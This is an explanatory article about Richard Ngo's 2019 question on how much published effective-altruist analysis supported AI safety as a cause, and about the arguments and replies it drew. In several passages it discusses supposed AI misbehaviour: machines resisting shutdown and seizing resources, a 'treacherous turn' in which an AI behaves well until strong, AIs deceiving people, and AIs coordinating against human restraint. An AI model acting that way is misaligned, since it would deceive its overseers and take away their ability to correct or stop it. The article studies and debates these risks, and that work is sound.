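# Richard Ngo's 2019 question about how much analysis effective altruists had done of AI safety

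## The published case for AI safety before September 2019

Effective altruism (EA) is a movement whose members try to use evidence and argument to find how to do the most good with a given amount of money or time. By 2019, AI safety, the work of preventing advanced AI systems from causing serious harm, was one of the causes its organisations promoted most. That September, Richard Ngo, who wrote about AI safety, asked on the movement's online forum how much published analysis supported that choice. He and others had already raised the same worry in public.

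### How effective altruists compare causes

The philosopher William MacAskill, in *The Definition of Effective Altruism* (2019), dated the movement's name to December 2011, when he and sixteen others chose it while founding the Centre for Effective Altruism. By 2019 thousands of people had chosen careers partly because of the movement's ideas, and more than 3,500 had pledged to give away at least a tenth of their income for life. The foundation Good Ventures was giving away over $200 million a year on the advice of the Open Philanthropy Project, the movement's largest grantmaker.

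Members call a broad problem that money and careers can go to, such as global poverty or AI risk, a cause area. Deciding which of these should get more is cause prioritisation. The careers adviser 80,000 Hours treats it as arithmetic. In 80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact*, the good that one extra dollar does is a product:

good done per extra dollar = scale × solvability × neglectedness

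Scale is the good that solving the problem would do. Solvability, which many writers call tractability, is the share of the problem that a given percentage increase in resources would solve. Neglectedness is the percentage by which one more dollar would increase resources, so it is high where few people work on the problem. The world spends about $300 billion a year on global health and under $100 million on factory farming, which makes factory farming more than a thousand times as neglected. Because the numbers differ so much, 80,000 Hours scores each factor on a logarithmic scale, where two points mean a factor of ten, and adds the scores.

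Solvability is usually the hardest factor to score. There is a record of what past spending on malaria achieved, but AI risk needs techniques nobody has invented yet, so its score is mostly a judgement call. According to *80,000 Hours focus area recommendations*, a page on an EA reference site, 80,000 Hours' 2016 ratings put AI risk first and, given the organisation's baseline assumptions, made it over a thousand times more promising than health in developing countries, a gap of more than six points. One assumption behind such scores is longtermism, the view that effects on future generations should dominate the comparison.

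### The classic arguments

The case for expecting a catastrophe came mainly from Eliezer Yudkowsky's essays and the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*. It starts from the orthogonality thesis, which Bostrom (2012) named in *The Superintelligent Will*. The thesis is that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal, so a very capable machine need not share human goals. It will have reason to gather resources and avoid being switched off, since both help with almost any goal. Nobody knows how to write down human values precisely, and a machine that optimises hard for something slightly different could leave very little of what people care about. There may also be no time to correct the mistake. *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, by Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues, took up I. J. Good's 1965 idea of an "intelligence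 explosion", in which machines smart enough to improve themselves keep finding further improvements and soon far surpass human ability. In the standard example, a factory owner tells such a machine to maximise paperclip production, and it takes over the world's resources to do so.

### The size of the bet on AI

In his 2018 talk at EA Global: London, *How sure are we about this AI stuff?*, Ben Garfinkel of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute gave a rough picture of effective altruists' involvement in AI safety. He said that about 5% of Open Philanthropy's grants went to AI risk, and that most surveyed members of the community did not rank AI first. Probably fewer than a hundred people in the world, he said, worked on technical safety or AI governance with the very long term in mind. But he added that career advisers and community builders often recommended the field, and that more people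 were changing careers to enter it than to work on most other causes.

Later figures for 2019 are somewhat higher. 80,000 Hours' *How resources in effective altruism are allocated across issues* (2021) put AI at about $40 million of the movement's $416 million spending that year, or 10%, against 44% for global health. 80,000 Hours describes these estimates as rough, and they are not directly comparable with Garfinkel's 5%, which covers one funder and may count grants rather than dollars. AI's share of labour was larger, at 18% of the work of the most engaged members. Its share of money and labour combined was 13%. The people with most influence over the portfolio wanted that share to roughly double. At a 2020 meeting of people from EA organisations, the average ideal share was 28%, though staff of longtermist groups were heavily represented there.

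Ordinary members were less sure, and in Rethink Priorities' *EA Survey 2019*, AI risk came third as a top priority, behind global poverty and climate change. When respondents had to choose one broad area, the long-term future was the most popular choice, with 41%. Support for prioritising AI also rose with involvement. Members of LessWrong, a discussion site with a long-standing interest in AI, had 2.5 times the odds of non-members of making AI a top priority. In Rethink Priorities' *EA Survey 2018*, people who had come to the movement through 80,000 Hours were more likely than others to put AI first.

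These results are weak evidence at best about the arguments. The surveys would look much the same whether people who spend more time in the movement hear good arguments and are persuaded, or mostly pick up the views of those around them. The statistical models also explained little of the variation in what people prioritised, at most 17% in either year.

### Garfinkel's doubts about the arguments

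Garfinkel began with the simplest case for working on AI: the long-term future matters most, technology will change it, and AI looks like the technology that will change it most. He accepted much of this but did not think it was enough to show that longtermists should work on AI. He argued that they need leverage, meaning an issue whose outcome is still undecided and will last once decided. An Englishman in 1780 who foresaw the industrial revolution, for example, could probably have done little to improve its effects on the present day. In the framework above, the simple case shows the problem's scale but not whether it is solvable.

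Readers of the transcript objected to the analogy. One pointed out that steam engines never threatened to kill everybody, while an AI accident might, and that safety research could lower the chance. Another noted that a triangular wheel was never going to work, whereas many different designs for powerful AI might, so early choices could matter. Both replies give a reason to think people could influence the outcome, but the first depends on the accident argument being sound, which Garfinkel later questioned.

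Garfinkel looked at three more specific cases. The case from instability is that competition over AI could raise the risk of war between great powers. He found this plausible and badly under-researched, but added that a medium-sized war might not affect the very long run. The case from lock-in is that decisions about AI could fix some feature of society for centuries. He thought history offered few examples of this besides the major religions, which have lasted for thousands of years, and even fewer in which people at the time could have known which outcome to want.

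The classic arguments for AI safety are about accidents, and Ngo complained partly that there was little to read. The writing on accidents large enough to derail civilisation was mostly *Superintelligence* and Yudkowsky's essays, plus a handful of shorter pieces. Most of it predated the rise of deep learning, the method behind modern AI. It relied on abstract notions such as "optimization power" and on thought experiments like the paperclip factory, and many AI researchers who encountered a summary of it found it implausible.

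He also had trouble matching the stories to real systems. They tend to involve one machine making a sudden leap in ability, which he saw no clear reason to expect. They often describe a machine that becomes capable and then receives a goal, while machine learning researchers usually supply the goal or feedback at the start, and the system becomes more capable as it trains. They also present human preferences as too subtle to specify, although engineers had already trained systems to recognise faces and fly helicopters, tasks that nobody can specify exactly either.

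One commenter thought Garfinkel had misread the classic texts. In those texts, the commenter argued, the leap comes from an AI improving itself, so the AI must already have a goal, and a catastrophe is possible whether the goal or the leap comes first. This correction about the order of events seems fair, but it does not address the point about helicopters and faces, which is that if machines can learn subtle things from examples, they might learn human values too.

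Garfinkel still did not advise people against the field. He knew of no cause with a decisive claim to improve the far future, and he thought AI work was "head and shoulders above most areas" because it was extremely neglected and had plausible routes to impact. He compared it with work on nuclear war, where one can at least put a lower bound on the risk, because nuclear war has nearly happened and it would be hard to be more than 99% sure that civilisation would recover. He could not find a comparable lower bound for AI. He argued that how much to invest in AI work should depend on arguments that people had mostly not yet written out. He developed this argument in a 2020 interview, 80,000 Hours' *Ben Garfinkel on scrutinising classic AI risk arguments*.

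Garfinkel also worried about why the community found AI so attractive. The subject is fun to talk about, interest in it had become part of the culture, and people get no feedback from the far future that would correct their mistakes. He proposed "justification drift" as a warning sign, meaning that interest in AI stays constant while the reasons for it change. Asked whether he had seen any, he gave himself as an example. He had started out worried about accidents and now gave more weight to instability, which might or might not have been a sensible update.

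### The shortage of critics

The online reply *Thoughts on Ben Garfinkel's "How sure are we about this AI stuff?"* singled out one point as the most important: "We have no good critics." Its writer, who believed the risk was real, could think of nobody who was both qualified to refute the arguments and seriously invested in doing so. Prominent machine learning researchers such as Andrew Ng and Yann LeCun considered the arguments too obviously misguided to spend time on.

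Commenters disagreed about what the shortage of informed critics meant. One noted that Holden Karnofsky of Open Philanthropy had been a critic and had changed his mind. This commenter argued that there are many separate routes to an AI disaster, so anyone who studies them closely will probably find one convincing, and a good case would therefore have few informed critics. Another asked when silence starts to count in a claim's favour. The best reply was that it depends on how many people have looked. The lack of critics of "2 + 2 = 4" is strong evidence because everyone uses arithmetic, but few outsiders had examined the case for AI risk, so their silence was much weaker evidence. Someone who had written sceptical pieces added that it was frustratingly hard to get anyone to answer them.

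There was more disagreement within the field. By early 2019 Eric Drexler and Rohin Shah had disputed the assumption that advanced AI will act as though maximising a single measure of value, and Robin Hanson and Paul Christiano had disputed the sudden leap in ability. The February 2019 issue of Shah's Alignment Newsletter, a digest of safety research, included a summary of Garfinkel's talk by a contributor signing as Richard. He regretted "a concerning lack of public high-quality engagement" with the field's basic ideas but saw signs of improvement over the previous few months. Much of that criticism concerned how AI might go wrong, and far less had been published on whether AI deserved priority over other causes.

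### Ngo's six arguments

Garfinkel had suggested that somebody simply ask worried people for their reasons and write them up. In January 2019 Ngo did something close to that. He had come back from a conference on beneficial AI struck by how much the participants' reasons differed, and in Ngo's *Disentangling arguments for the importance of AI safety* (2019) he listed at least six, each of which a person could accept while rejecting the rest:

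1. *Maximisers are dangerous.* This is the classic argument of Yudkowsky and Bostrom.
2. *The target loading problem.* Even with a perfect description of what we want, nobody knows how to build an agent that actually tries to do it. Evolution selected humans for genetic fitness, and humans want many other things.
3. *The prosaic alignment problem.* AI built with familiar methods comes to dominate the economy, competition punishes anyone who slows down to make it safer, and its decisions become too complex for people to correct.
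4. *The human safety problem.* No human, and no institution we know of, would reliably use absolute power well over very long periods, so an AI that faithfully carried out human values could still lead somewhere terrible.
5. *Misuse and vulnerabilities.* An AI that does exactly what its users intend could still help them to invent weapons or run a permanent dictatorship.
6. *The argument from large impacts.* In its weak form, AI will matter at least as much as the industrial revolution, so it is worth studying how to steer it. In its strong form, humans will become the second most intelligent species on the planet and should expect to lose control of their future.

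Ngo saw two ways to interpret a list like this. Other things equal, more arguments for a conclusion make it more likely to be true, and a complicated subject may have many dangers. He compared the list to the reasons someone might have given for fearing nuclear weapons before they existed: deliberate use, accidental use, a chain reaction larger than anyone expected, and political upheaval. Campaigners in the 1930s might have disagreed completely about which of these mattered and still have been right to worry.

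But weak arguments are easy to produce, and one strong argument is worth more than many weak ones. If a field keeps its conclusion while its reasons change, its members may be looking for support for something they already believe, which is the drift Garfinkel described. Ngo added that nobody had made clear which assumptions the arguments shared. Six arguments that depend on the same premise all fail if that premise is false. He later added a note to the post saying that he had come to see the first three arguments and the strong form of the sixth as facets of one argument. The list had therefore offered less independent support than its length suggested.

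People disagreed about whether the reasons for working on AI safety had really changed. Under the Alignment Forum copy of *Disentangling arguments for the importance of AI safety*, a commenter who had been involved from the early days said that many of the supposedly newer arguments had existed then too, but had received less attention in print. Ngo, calling himself a newcomer, replied that he thought researchers now talked less about self-improving machines and more about the effects of scaling up hardware, that more of them expected gradual progress, and that they took the prosaic problem more seriously. He considered a mere change of emphasis harmless, but counted it as weak evidence against the field's importance if early proponents had changed their minds, or if newcomers had joined because of the old arguments and then replaced them.

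Another commenter objected that even an important field would show some turnover of this sort, so only an unusual amount should count. Ngo maintained his view, but said that finding more turnover than he had expected might only move his opinion of the original arguments from "absolutely incredible" to "very very good". His larger complaint was that the AI safety community was "still confused about the very problem we are facing". He thought people without technical training could do much of the work of clearing up that confusion, provided they published it.

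## What Ngo asked, and why

Eight months later, on 6 September 2019, Ngo posted *How much EA analysis of AI safety as a cause area exists?* on the Effective Altruism Forum to find out how much of that work existed. He wrote that AI safety had "become a big deal in EA" and that he was curious how much "due diligence" the community as a whole had done on it. The host of AXRP's podcast interview *First Principles of AGI Safety with Richard Ngo* (2022) introduced him as a governance and forecasting researcher at OpenAI who had been a research engineer at DeepMind and had designed a course called AGI Safety Fundamentals.

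### The criteria

Ngo knew that effective altruists had discussed the subject a great deal in person, but it is very hard to judge whether such discussions contain anything new or good. He thought it better to count work that met three conditions:

1. It is publicly available.
2. It engages in detail with the core arguments for why AI might be dangerous (type A), or it tries to evaluate how credible those arguments are without engaging with them directly (type B).
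3. EA motivated or instigated it.

To give examples that are not Ngo's, asking whether a machine with the wrong goal would resist being switched off is type A work, while asking how many machine learning researchers share that worry, or how often past warnings about new technologies came true, is type B work. People who cannot follow the technical argument can do type B work, but it can only be as good as the judgement of the experts it relies on.

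Ngo included the last condition because he wanted to know how much harder it would have been, had EA never formed, for an impartial observer in 2019 to judge whether working on AI safety was important. The condition also looks like a way of assigning credit, which Ngo said he was wary of focusing on too much. The clearest evidence that EA made a difference would be a large body of relevant work by people who had jobs at EA organisations, held EA grants, or had come to AI safety through the movement. The last of these is stronger evidence than a grant, because a grant may pay for work that its author would have done anyway, while someone the movement persuaded to take up the subject would more likely have been doing something else.

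The criteria are narrower than the post's title. They cover arguments that AI is dangerous, which concern the scale of the problem but not its solvability or neglectedness. A paper solely on whether safety research was likely to help, given that AI is dangerous, would have been relevant to the choice of cause but not clearly type A or type B.

### What Ngo counted

Six entries in the post were type A work that met all the conditions. Two were large bodies of writing, one by Holden Karnofsky and one by the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano. The others were a sequence of posts by Rohin Shah, some posts by Jeff Kaufman, a research agenda by Allan Dafoe, who works on AI governance, and a report by Tom Sittler.

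Ngo listed four more sources that met the third condition only in part, or that he was unsure about: two articles by Luke Muehlhauser, a report by Eric Drexler, Ben Hoffman's blog, and AI Impacts, a project that gathers evidence about the future of AI.

Ngo left out three well-known works. He thought a report by 80,000 Hours mentioned the arguments without thoroughly evaluating them. He excluded *Superintelligence* because Bostrom had been developing its ideas since well before the EA movement started. Even if Bostrom had received EA money while writing it, Ngo did not think the book was a central example of what he was looking for. He gave no reason for excluding the AI Foom debate, an exchange between Yudkowsky and Robin Hanson about whether AI would make a sudden leap in ability. It took place mostly in 2008, three years before the movement had a name, so he probably excluded it for the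 same reason as *Superintelligence*.

Leaving out *Superintelligence* makes sense for the counterfactual question, but it also suggests part of the answer. GiveWell, the charity evaluator from which Open Philanthropy grew, recommended the book in *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence* to readers who wanted to get up to speed. An observer in a world without EA could probably have read the book too, but would have lacked later work that tested its claims. Two of the works on Ngo's list are examples of such testing.

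### Kaufman's interviews and Sittler's report

Kaufman spent most of July 2017 trying to evaluate the risk from AI smarter than humans, largely by talking to researchers. A little over a week in, in *Superintelligence Risk Project Update* (2017), he described three main views about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of what people can:

- AGI is too far away for anyone to know what it will be like, so work on its safety cannot make progress yet. He thought most machine learning researchers believed this.
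- AGI may resemble current systems, or lessons from current systems may carry over to it, so making today's systems more transparent and robust is useful. This was especially common among people working on AGI.
- Safe AGI requires a theory of what intelligence is and how to make decisions under uncertainty. Kaufman associated this view with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded, and found it relatively popular within EA.

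The disagreements came down to whether AGI will look like existing systems, whether theory can advance without constant testing on real ones, and whether people can trust a system without a proof that it is safe.

In the conclusion of his *Superintelligence Risk Project* (2017), Kaufman reported that machine learning researchers were generally negative about the theoretical approach. Michael Littman, a computer scientist at Brown University, worried that people in the field were making mutually consistent deductions that nobody had tested against the world. Kaufman was also sceptical of the theoretical approach, but more favourable to work on current systems. He thought the value of that work depended on how near AGI was. It would be directly useful if AGI was near. Even if AGI was far off, early work might lay foundations, train a group of researchers and stop the profession from deciding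 that safety was not its business. But the research would get easier as the technology developed, and later researchers would be less likely to solve the wrong problem. He leaned towards thinking that most of it was better done later.

Kaufman ended up unconvinced that AI risk should be a high priority, or that it shouldn't be. He thought the questions were answerable but would take much deeper knowledge of machine learning than he had. In the meantime he favoured slow, steady growth of the field. His investigation is close to what Ngo meant by due diligence, since he set out to evaluate the cause and published a result that would not have pleased either side. It is also less purely type A than its place on the list suggests, because much of his evidence concerned what experts believed and why they differed. They differed so widely that this evidence could not settle the matter for him.

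Sittler's report is almost certainly *A shift in arguments for AI risk*, published in May 2019 under the name Tom Adamczewski on the blog Fragile Credences. According to Pablo's entry *Oxford Prioritisation Project* on an EA reference site, Sittler co-wrote an article on the same blog in 2017.

Adamczewski argued that the case in *Superintelligence* depends on the sudden jump in ability that Garfinkel had doubted. The jump would let one system gain a decisive advantage over everyone else and would prevent people from solving the problem by trial and error. It would also make possible a "treacherous turn", in which an AI behaves well while it is weak and stops once it is strong. If progress were gradual, people would presumably first see less capable systems try to deceive them and fail.

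By 2019 several arguments for working on AI did not depend on the jump. Christiano and Katja Grace relied on something like the prosaic alignment problem from Ngo's January list, in which companies deploy AI throughout the economy before anyone knows how to align it (make it want what people want). Others pointed to misuse, war between great powers, or competition that wears away what people value. Adamczewski found that these arguments were generally less detailed than the older argument, and that the dangers unrelated to alignment were rarely large enough to threaten humanity's whole future.

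Readers of the LessWrong copy of *A shift in arguments for AI risk* disagreed about how much gradual progress would help. One thought people might notice misalignment early but be unable to fix it, and might keep using the system because it was aligned enough to be useful. Another imagined decades of worsening accidents, while governments argued over the response and some sped up research, until one accident was catastrophic. A third pointed out that someone who thinks a sudden jump is unlikely can still prioritise AI because of that possibility, as long as the chance is not tiny.

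Adamczewski's findings make Ngo's count harder to interpret. If the most detailed argument relies on a jump that many people no longer expect, a long list of type A work could mostly evaluate an argument that no longer explains why those people work on AI. Adamczewski wanted researchers to say which arguments motivated them, partly so that people choosing between causes would know which arguments to check.

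### Three questions behind the question

A forum user, Wei Dai, asked why Bostrom did not count as part of EA. Ngo thought his answer explained his motives much better than the original post had, so he copied most of it into the post. The answer began with a short history in which a few transhumanists, people who hope to use technology to transform the human condition, came up with the key ideas. The rationalist community, which formed around their blogs, added to these ideas. EA arrived later, focused at first on causes such as global poverty, and over time its investigations convinced many members that AI safety mattered.

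Ngo wanted to know how valuable it is to build up the EA movement, how much to change his mind when he learns that EAs agree about something, and how much evidence other people's opinions provide that AI safety is important. Answering each question requires counting a different group of people.

The value of the EA movement depends on what it caused, so only work that EA itself motivated should count. Trust in an EA consensus depends on how EAs come to agree, so for that purpose Ngo would count anyone likely to examine other popular EA beliefs critically. He conceded that his third condition should also have admitted people with motives very similar to those of EAs. When weighing other people's opinions, he would give most weight to people who differed from the originators and had worked out the arguments for themselves, because if everyone who worries about AI has the same background, they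 may share the same biases.

The table applies these rules to Bostrom, Christiano and an imagined EA who came to AI from work on global poverty. Christiano's first two entries follow from his place on Ngo's list, and Ngo agreed in the comments that Christiano should count for less on the last question.

| | Value of building EA | Trust in an EA consensus | Weight of others' opinions |
|---|---|---|---|
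| Nick Bostrom | No, unless EA made his book better or earlier | Partly | Very little |
| Paul Christiano | Yes | Yes | Reduced |
| EA who came from global poverty and investigated AI | Yes | Yes, the best kind of evidence | Most, if they rederived the arguments |

The imagined EA adds evidence as well as another believer only because they investigated. Someone who moved from malaria to AI because friends they respected had done so would add another believer but hardly any evidence.

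### Information cascades

Ngo worried that EAs might have reached the consensus through an "information cascade", a term from economics. *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) defines a cascade as a situation in which a person who has seen what others did does best to copy the person before, regardless of their own information. For example, a referee who hears that two other journals have rejected a manuscript has good reason to lean towards rejection, since no referee judges quality perfectly. Nobody in the model is foolish or eager to conform, but once people start copying, their choices no longer reveal anything about what they privately knew.

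A made-up example, which is not Ngo's, shows how much evidence can disappear. Twenty people decide one after another whether AI safety deserves priority, starting from even odds. Each has a private verdict that is right 70% of the time and independent of the others. A favourable verdict is 0.7/0.3, or 7/3, times as likely if the cause deserves priority as if it does not, so each one multiplies the odds by 7/3. If all twenty verdicts are favourable, the odds are

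(7/3)²⁰ ≈ 23 million to 1.

Now suppose that only the first two people act on their own verdicts, that both are favourable, and that everyone knows this. The odds are

(7/3)² = 49 to 9, or a probability of about 84%.

If the third person's verdict is unfavourable, multiplying the odds by 3/7 lowers them to 7 to 3, which still favours the cause, so the third person joins. The fourth person learns nothing from this, because the third would have joined either way. The fourth therefore starts from the same odds and also joins, whatever their own verdict. The same is true of the remaining sixteen, so all twenty people support the cause on the evidence of the first two.

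Even 84% is too high, because in the model of Bikhchandani and colleagues a person whose evidence is evenly balanced tosses a coin, so the second person might have agreed by luck. Two matching choices then give odds of only about 3 to 1, or 75%. In a later review, *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (2021), Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues showed that if the first person has a reputation for being even slightly better informed, the second defers immediately and so does everyone else. Agreement among all twenty is then worth little more than one verdict. The Sanhedrin, the high court of ancient Judea, guarded against this by having its judges vote in order from most junior to most senior.

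An outsider who only counts supporters sees twenty out of twenty in every version. But when people can see one another's evidence as well as their choices, according to the 2021 review, the evidence keeps accumulating and a large group almost surely settles on the right answer. This is a good argument for Ngo's insistence on public work, because an EA who publishes an investigation gives later readers something to check rather than just a career change to copy.

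Cascades are also fragile. Since everyone knows that the majority view rests on little evidence, one new public finding can be enough to make people rely on their own information again. If EA's interest in AI were a cascade, a single good critique could have had a large effect. But real people may not realise how little evidence lies behind a majority view, and may count each follower as independent evidence.

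EA probably fitted neither version of the example. Its members talked and argued instead of silently watching one another, so some evidence must have spread. But their verdicts were not independent, because many had read the same few texts. Twenty people could each study *Superintelligence* carefully and all miss the same mistake, and their agreement would then be little better evidence than one reader's verdict. That would not be a cascade, since all of them checked. Ngo had this kind of shared bias in mind when he asked about other people's opinions, and more checking by similar people would not necessarily remove it.

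### Unpublished work

Counting only public work misses a good deal. Adamczewski wrote his report in February 2019 and published it three months later, despite what he called "significant flaws", because he was starting a new job and did not expect to have time to update it. He thanked a dozen people for help with earlier versions, including Drexler, Shah and Ngo, and said that many of the ideas were originally Garfinkel's. If the new job had begun before he posted the report, Ngo's count would not have included any of that work.

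A commenter on *A shift in arguments for AI risk* guessed that it had been a Google document that many people discussed privately, and found this discouraging. Some of the open questions seemed to have fairly obvious answers, but an outsider could not tell whether anyone had already suggested those answers, or why the author had not used them. Private discussion can therefore reduce public discussion.

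Interviews can also go unpublished or come out late. Kaufman let his interviewees decide at any time whether he could publish his notes. One of them revised a draft with him until it reflected their views accurately, then decided against publishing it in any form. GiveWell said its main source on recent progress in AI had been "conversations with AI researchers", and expected to publish extensive notes from one conversation. Garfinkel recorded his long interview about the weaknesses of the case in *Superintelligence* roughly a year before 80,000 Hours released it in 2020. One of the most detailed criticisms by anyone in the movement may therefore already have been recorded when Ngo posted his question, but most readers could not yet hear it.

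Ngo was right to leave out unpublished work when asking the counterfactual question, because his impartial observer could not have used it. The omission is more serious for the question about consensus, because the public list would probably be short whether EAs had copied one another or had investigated thoroughly without writing it up.

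## How readers answered

### The exchange with Wei Dai

Wei Dai asked under Ngo's post why Bostrom did not count as part of EA. To Dai, Bostrom seemed very interested in doing altruism effectively, and his essay *Astronomical Waste*, about how much value the far future could contain, seemed to be one of the movement's intellectual foundations.

This objection matters mainly for deciding whether to trust an EA consensus, since the quality of Bostrom's work is some evidence of how carefully people who think like EAs examine a question. It does little to show that building the movement is valuable, because EA can't take much credit for ideas that helped create it.

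Wei Dai then asked why Ngo wanted to separate EA investigations from others, since someone who wants to know whether AI safety matters should use every investigation, whoever carried it out. The one reason Wei Dai could think of was that an outsider might reject AI safety simply because they cared little about the far future, but that would not justify counting Bostrom's work only partly.

Ngo replied that he wanted answers to questions unrelated to AI as well, and that they would be much easier to answer if he could trust what EAs agreed on. In the last comment of the exchange, Wei Dai doubted that trust would carry over from AI safety to other topics, because EA might have investigated AI safety well and the others badly. Wei Dai added that it didn't seem hard to look at the investigations on each topic.

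Wei Dai was right about AI safety itself, since you learn more from reading an investigation than from knowing who agrees with it. The objection doesn't affect Ngo's question about the value of the movement, because answering that requires knowing who caused what. Wei Dai was also partly right about trust, since a movement could check malaria charities carefully and take its views on AI from a few essays. But checking everything is harder than Wei Dai suggested. Kaufman spent most of a month on AI risk alone and was still undecided, so anyone comparing ten causes will have to take some conclusions on trust.

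Wei Dai also asked for evidence for a claim in Ngo's short history of the field, that EA's investigative work had convinced many EAs to work on AI safety. Ngo stood by the claim, though he had no survey to support it. He was thinking of more than 50 people, or more than 25% of committed EAs, including people studying machine learning in order to work on safety. Fifty would be a large share of the field, since Garfinkel had guessed that it had fewer than a hundred people, although he was not counting students.

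Even an accurate count of people who changed their minds could not rule out an information cascade. A survey would need questions about what each person had read and checked before changing their mind.

### Agreement from beth

A user called beth treated Ngo's question as an assessment and told him it was "correct". Given how much money and effort was going into AI safety, beth worried that EA had not done due diligence on it. beth said there was a severe lack of writing arguing that AI safety work is ineffective, and that many basic arguments, some of them easy to make, had not been written down anywhere.

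beth did not say what those arguments were, so readers could not judge how good they were. The complaint was about whether safety work helps, which Ngo's criteria did not clearly cover.

### Vinding's case against prioritising AI

A user called antimonyanthony answered beth by pointing to Magnus Vinding's *Why Altruists Should Perhaps Not Prioritize Artificial Intelligence* (2018), which had been public for a year. The user disagreed with its conclusion but called it one of the most thoughtful EA analyses on that side, and thought it was type A work that met Ngo's criteria. Vinding, who gives priority to reducing suffering, was replying point by point to *Altruists Should Prioritize Artificial Intelligence* (2016) by Lukas Gloor, who shared that aim. Gloor's essay looks like type A work too, but nobody in the thread nominated it.

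Gloor's argument has five main premises, and Vinding disputed all of them to some degree:

1. *AI could reach human level this century.* Gloor cited a survey in which the median answer from leading AI researchers gave it a 50% chance by 2050. Vinding replied that the survey defined human-level AI as the ability to do most human professions, and professions change. As machines take over jobs, people move to work that machines can't do.
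2. *AI could go far beyond human level.* Vinding agreed that computers already beat people at many mental tasks, but doubted that there is always much room at the top. The best human chess rating is 2882, and estimates put perfect play at around 3600.
3. *The change could be fast, because AI would improve itself.* Vinding answered that people already use their best machines to build better ones, and growth has not exploded. Better hardware also depends on mining, transport and energy, which cleverer software can speed up only so much. Most engines and power plants already run at 15 to 40% of the maximum efficiency that physics allows, so they cannot double it more than a couple of times.
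4. *A superintelligent AI would be indifferent to human wellbeing by default.* Vinding expected programmers to put a lot of work into making software do what people want, with or without altruists. He also thought ability was harder to build than the right goal. Every version of DeepMind's Go program had the goal of winning at Go, and the difficulty was making it good at the game.
5. *Such an AI would seize control, protect its goal and settle space, perhaps creating vast suffering.* Vinding saw no reason why one system should become more powerful than the rest of civilisation, which would have advanced machines of its own. He thought humans were more likely than a rogue AI to settle space, and that they could cause just as much suffering.

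The chess example is weaker than it looks. Under the standard rating formula, a player with a 700-point advantage should score about 98%, so the weaker player would lose almost every game. Vinding called this gap quite small. The third reply is stronger, though it applies better to hardware than to software, where using a new idea doesn't require building a mine or a factory first.

Vinding then treated Gloor's case as a chain of eight steps and multiplied their probabilities. With made-up numbers of 93% to 99% per step, roughly where he thought Gloor stood, the whole chain comes to 77%. With numbers closer to his own views, it comes to about 0.000004%. Someone in between, at 50% per step, would get

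0.5⁸ ≈ 0.004, or 0.4%,

and someone who gave each step 75% would get about 10%. He argued that even these figures would not justify putting Gloor's scenarios ahead of everything else.

The method makes it easy to get a low number. The same argument in four steps at 75% each would come to 32%, so the result depends on how many steps one divides it into. The method also gives the probability of only one scenario, and AI could go badly in others. Even a 10% probability could be enough to justify work on the problem if the stakes are high enough and the work helps. Vinding makes a better point about opportunity cost. Whether 10% is enough depends on what else altruists could do, and he thought they had looked at too few alternatives.

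### Two ambiguous terms

Another user, John Maxwell, asked for a summary of the "quite lengthy" critique, and antimonyanthony wrote one. Vinding called it "fairly fair" and added some corrections. He summed up his own case as a complaint about two equivocations, or words that change meaning partway through an argument.

The argument "AI will shape the future, so we should work on AI safety" moves from a claim about outcomes to a recommendation that usually means writing safe software. Vinding compared this to saying that because humans control the future, we should concentrate on writing safe human genomes. People could also influence an AI-dominated future through politics, institutions or moral attitudes. In *What does a future dominated by AI imply?*, Vinding later criticised the same quick inference from an AI-dominated future to technical research on sudden leaps in ability.

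Vinding said he supported the work of Gloor's organisation, the Foundational Research Institute, on AI and s-risks (risks of suffering on an astronomical scale). He disagreed about how large a share of resources such work should get.

The second equivocation is over "intelligence", which can mean the general ability to achieve goals or cognitive skill, roughly what IQ tests measure in people. Raising everyone's IQ to 200 overnight would not make their cars faster or their power stations produce more electricity. Humans achieve most of their goals through hands, tools, institutions and other people, so a machine with far more cognitive skill than any human would not automatically be better than humanity at achieving goals.

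The distinction is sound, and arguments for AI risk often blur it. But a clever machine could use the economy without rebuilding it, just as generals use weapons they didn't make. It could pay, persuade or deceive people who control what it needs. Vinding would answer that everyone else has access to the same economy, and to capable machines as well. The disagreement is then about whether one system, or a group of systems acting together, could get far enough ahead of the rest.

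antimonyanthony's summary also made explicit a premise about how machines acquire this broader ability. If they need long trial and error in the real world, or cooperation with humans in the economy, people should have time to notice a dangerous system and stop it. Progress up to late 2026 has weakened this premise for work done on computers: 80,000 Hours' *Will we have AGI by 2030?* describes how reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error that can run largely inside computers, taught models to reason and complete tasks, and according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, spending on coding agents by OpenAI's researchers was doubling roughly every month by October 2026. The premise remains more plausible for mines and factories.

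### One system or many

Vinding thought people picture a future with AI too simply, as shaped by one or a few agents who get what they want. He expected countless specialised systems to compete and cooperate, as companies and people do now.

Wei Dai gave two reasons to doubt this that did not depend on a sudden leap in ability. First, Wei Dai's earlier post *Strategic implications of AIs' ability to coordinate at low cost* argued that AIs will find it much easier to work together than humans do. Two AIs might even merge into a single agent by combining their utility functions, the measures of value that each tries to maximise. The second reason was that AGI will greatly increase economies of scale, the advantages that large organisations have over small ones.

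Vinding did not see how easy coordination contradicted his view. AIs that shared a final goal, such as economic growth, would still gain from specialising, and specialists know different things and try different approaches. He thought specialisation would happen even if a single AI took over and filled the world with copies of itself.

Wei Dai asked what this had to do with how much effort to put into alignment research today. Vinding replied that the less the structure of a particular AGI determines the future, the less it is worth investing in that structure.

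Vinding's picture of many specialised AIs is a good reason to doubt a takeover by a single machine, but a weaker reason to spend less on alignment. Such a world could still go badly for humans if most of the AIs were slightly misaligned, which is roughly the prosaic alignment problem on Ngo's January list. If Wei Dai was right about coordination, the AIs might also cooperate with one another more easily than humans could cooperate to restrain them.

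Another user, Milan Griffes, suggested a text on a similar disagreement, Scott Alexander's *Book Review* (Slate Star Codex, 2019), which discussed Eric Drexler's report *Reframing Superintelligence*. Drexler expected advanced AI to consist of separate services. For example, a superintelligent translation program would translate extremely well but would not want anything, not even to become a better translator. Drexler accepted that someone would eventually build a dangerous agent with its own goals, but hoped that by then people would have superintelligent services to help contain it.

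Alexander found this plausible but had doubts. Some tasks, such as planning a defence against a nuclear attack, have few past examples to learn from and seem to need general common sense. Agents might also be easier to train than services, or perform better. He reached no firm conclusion.

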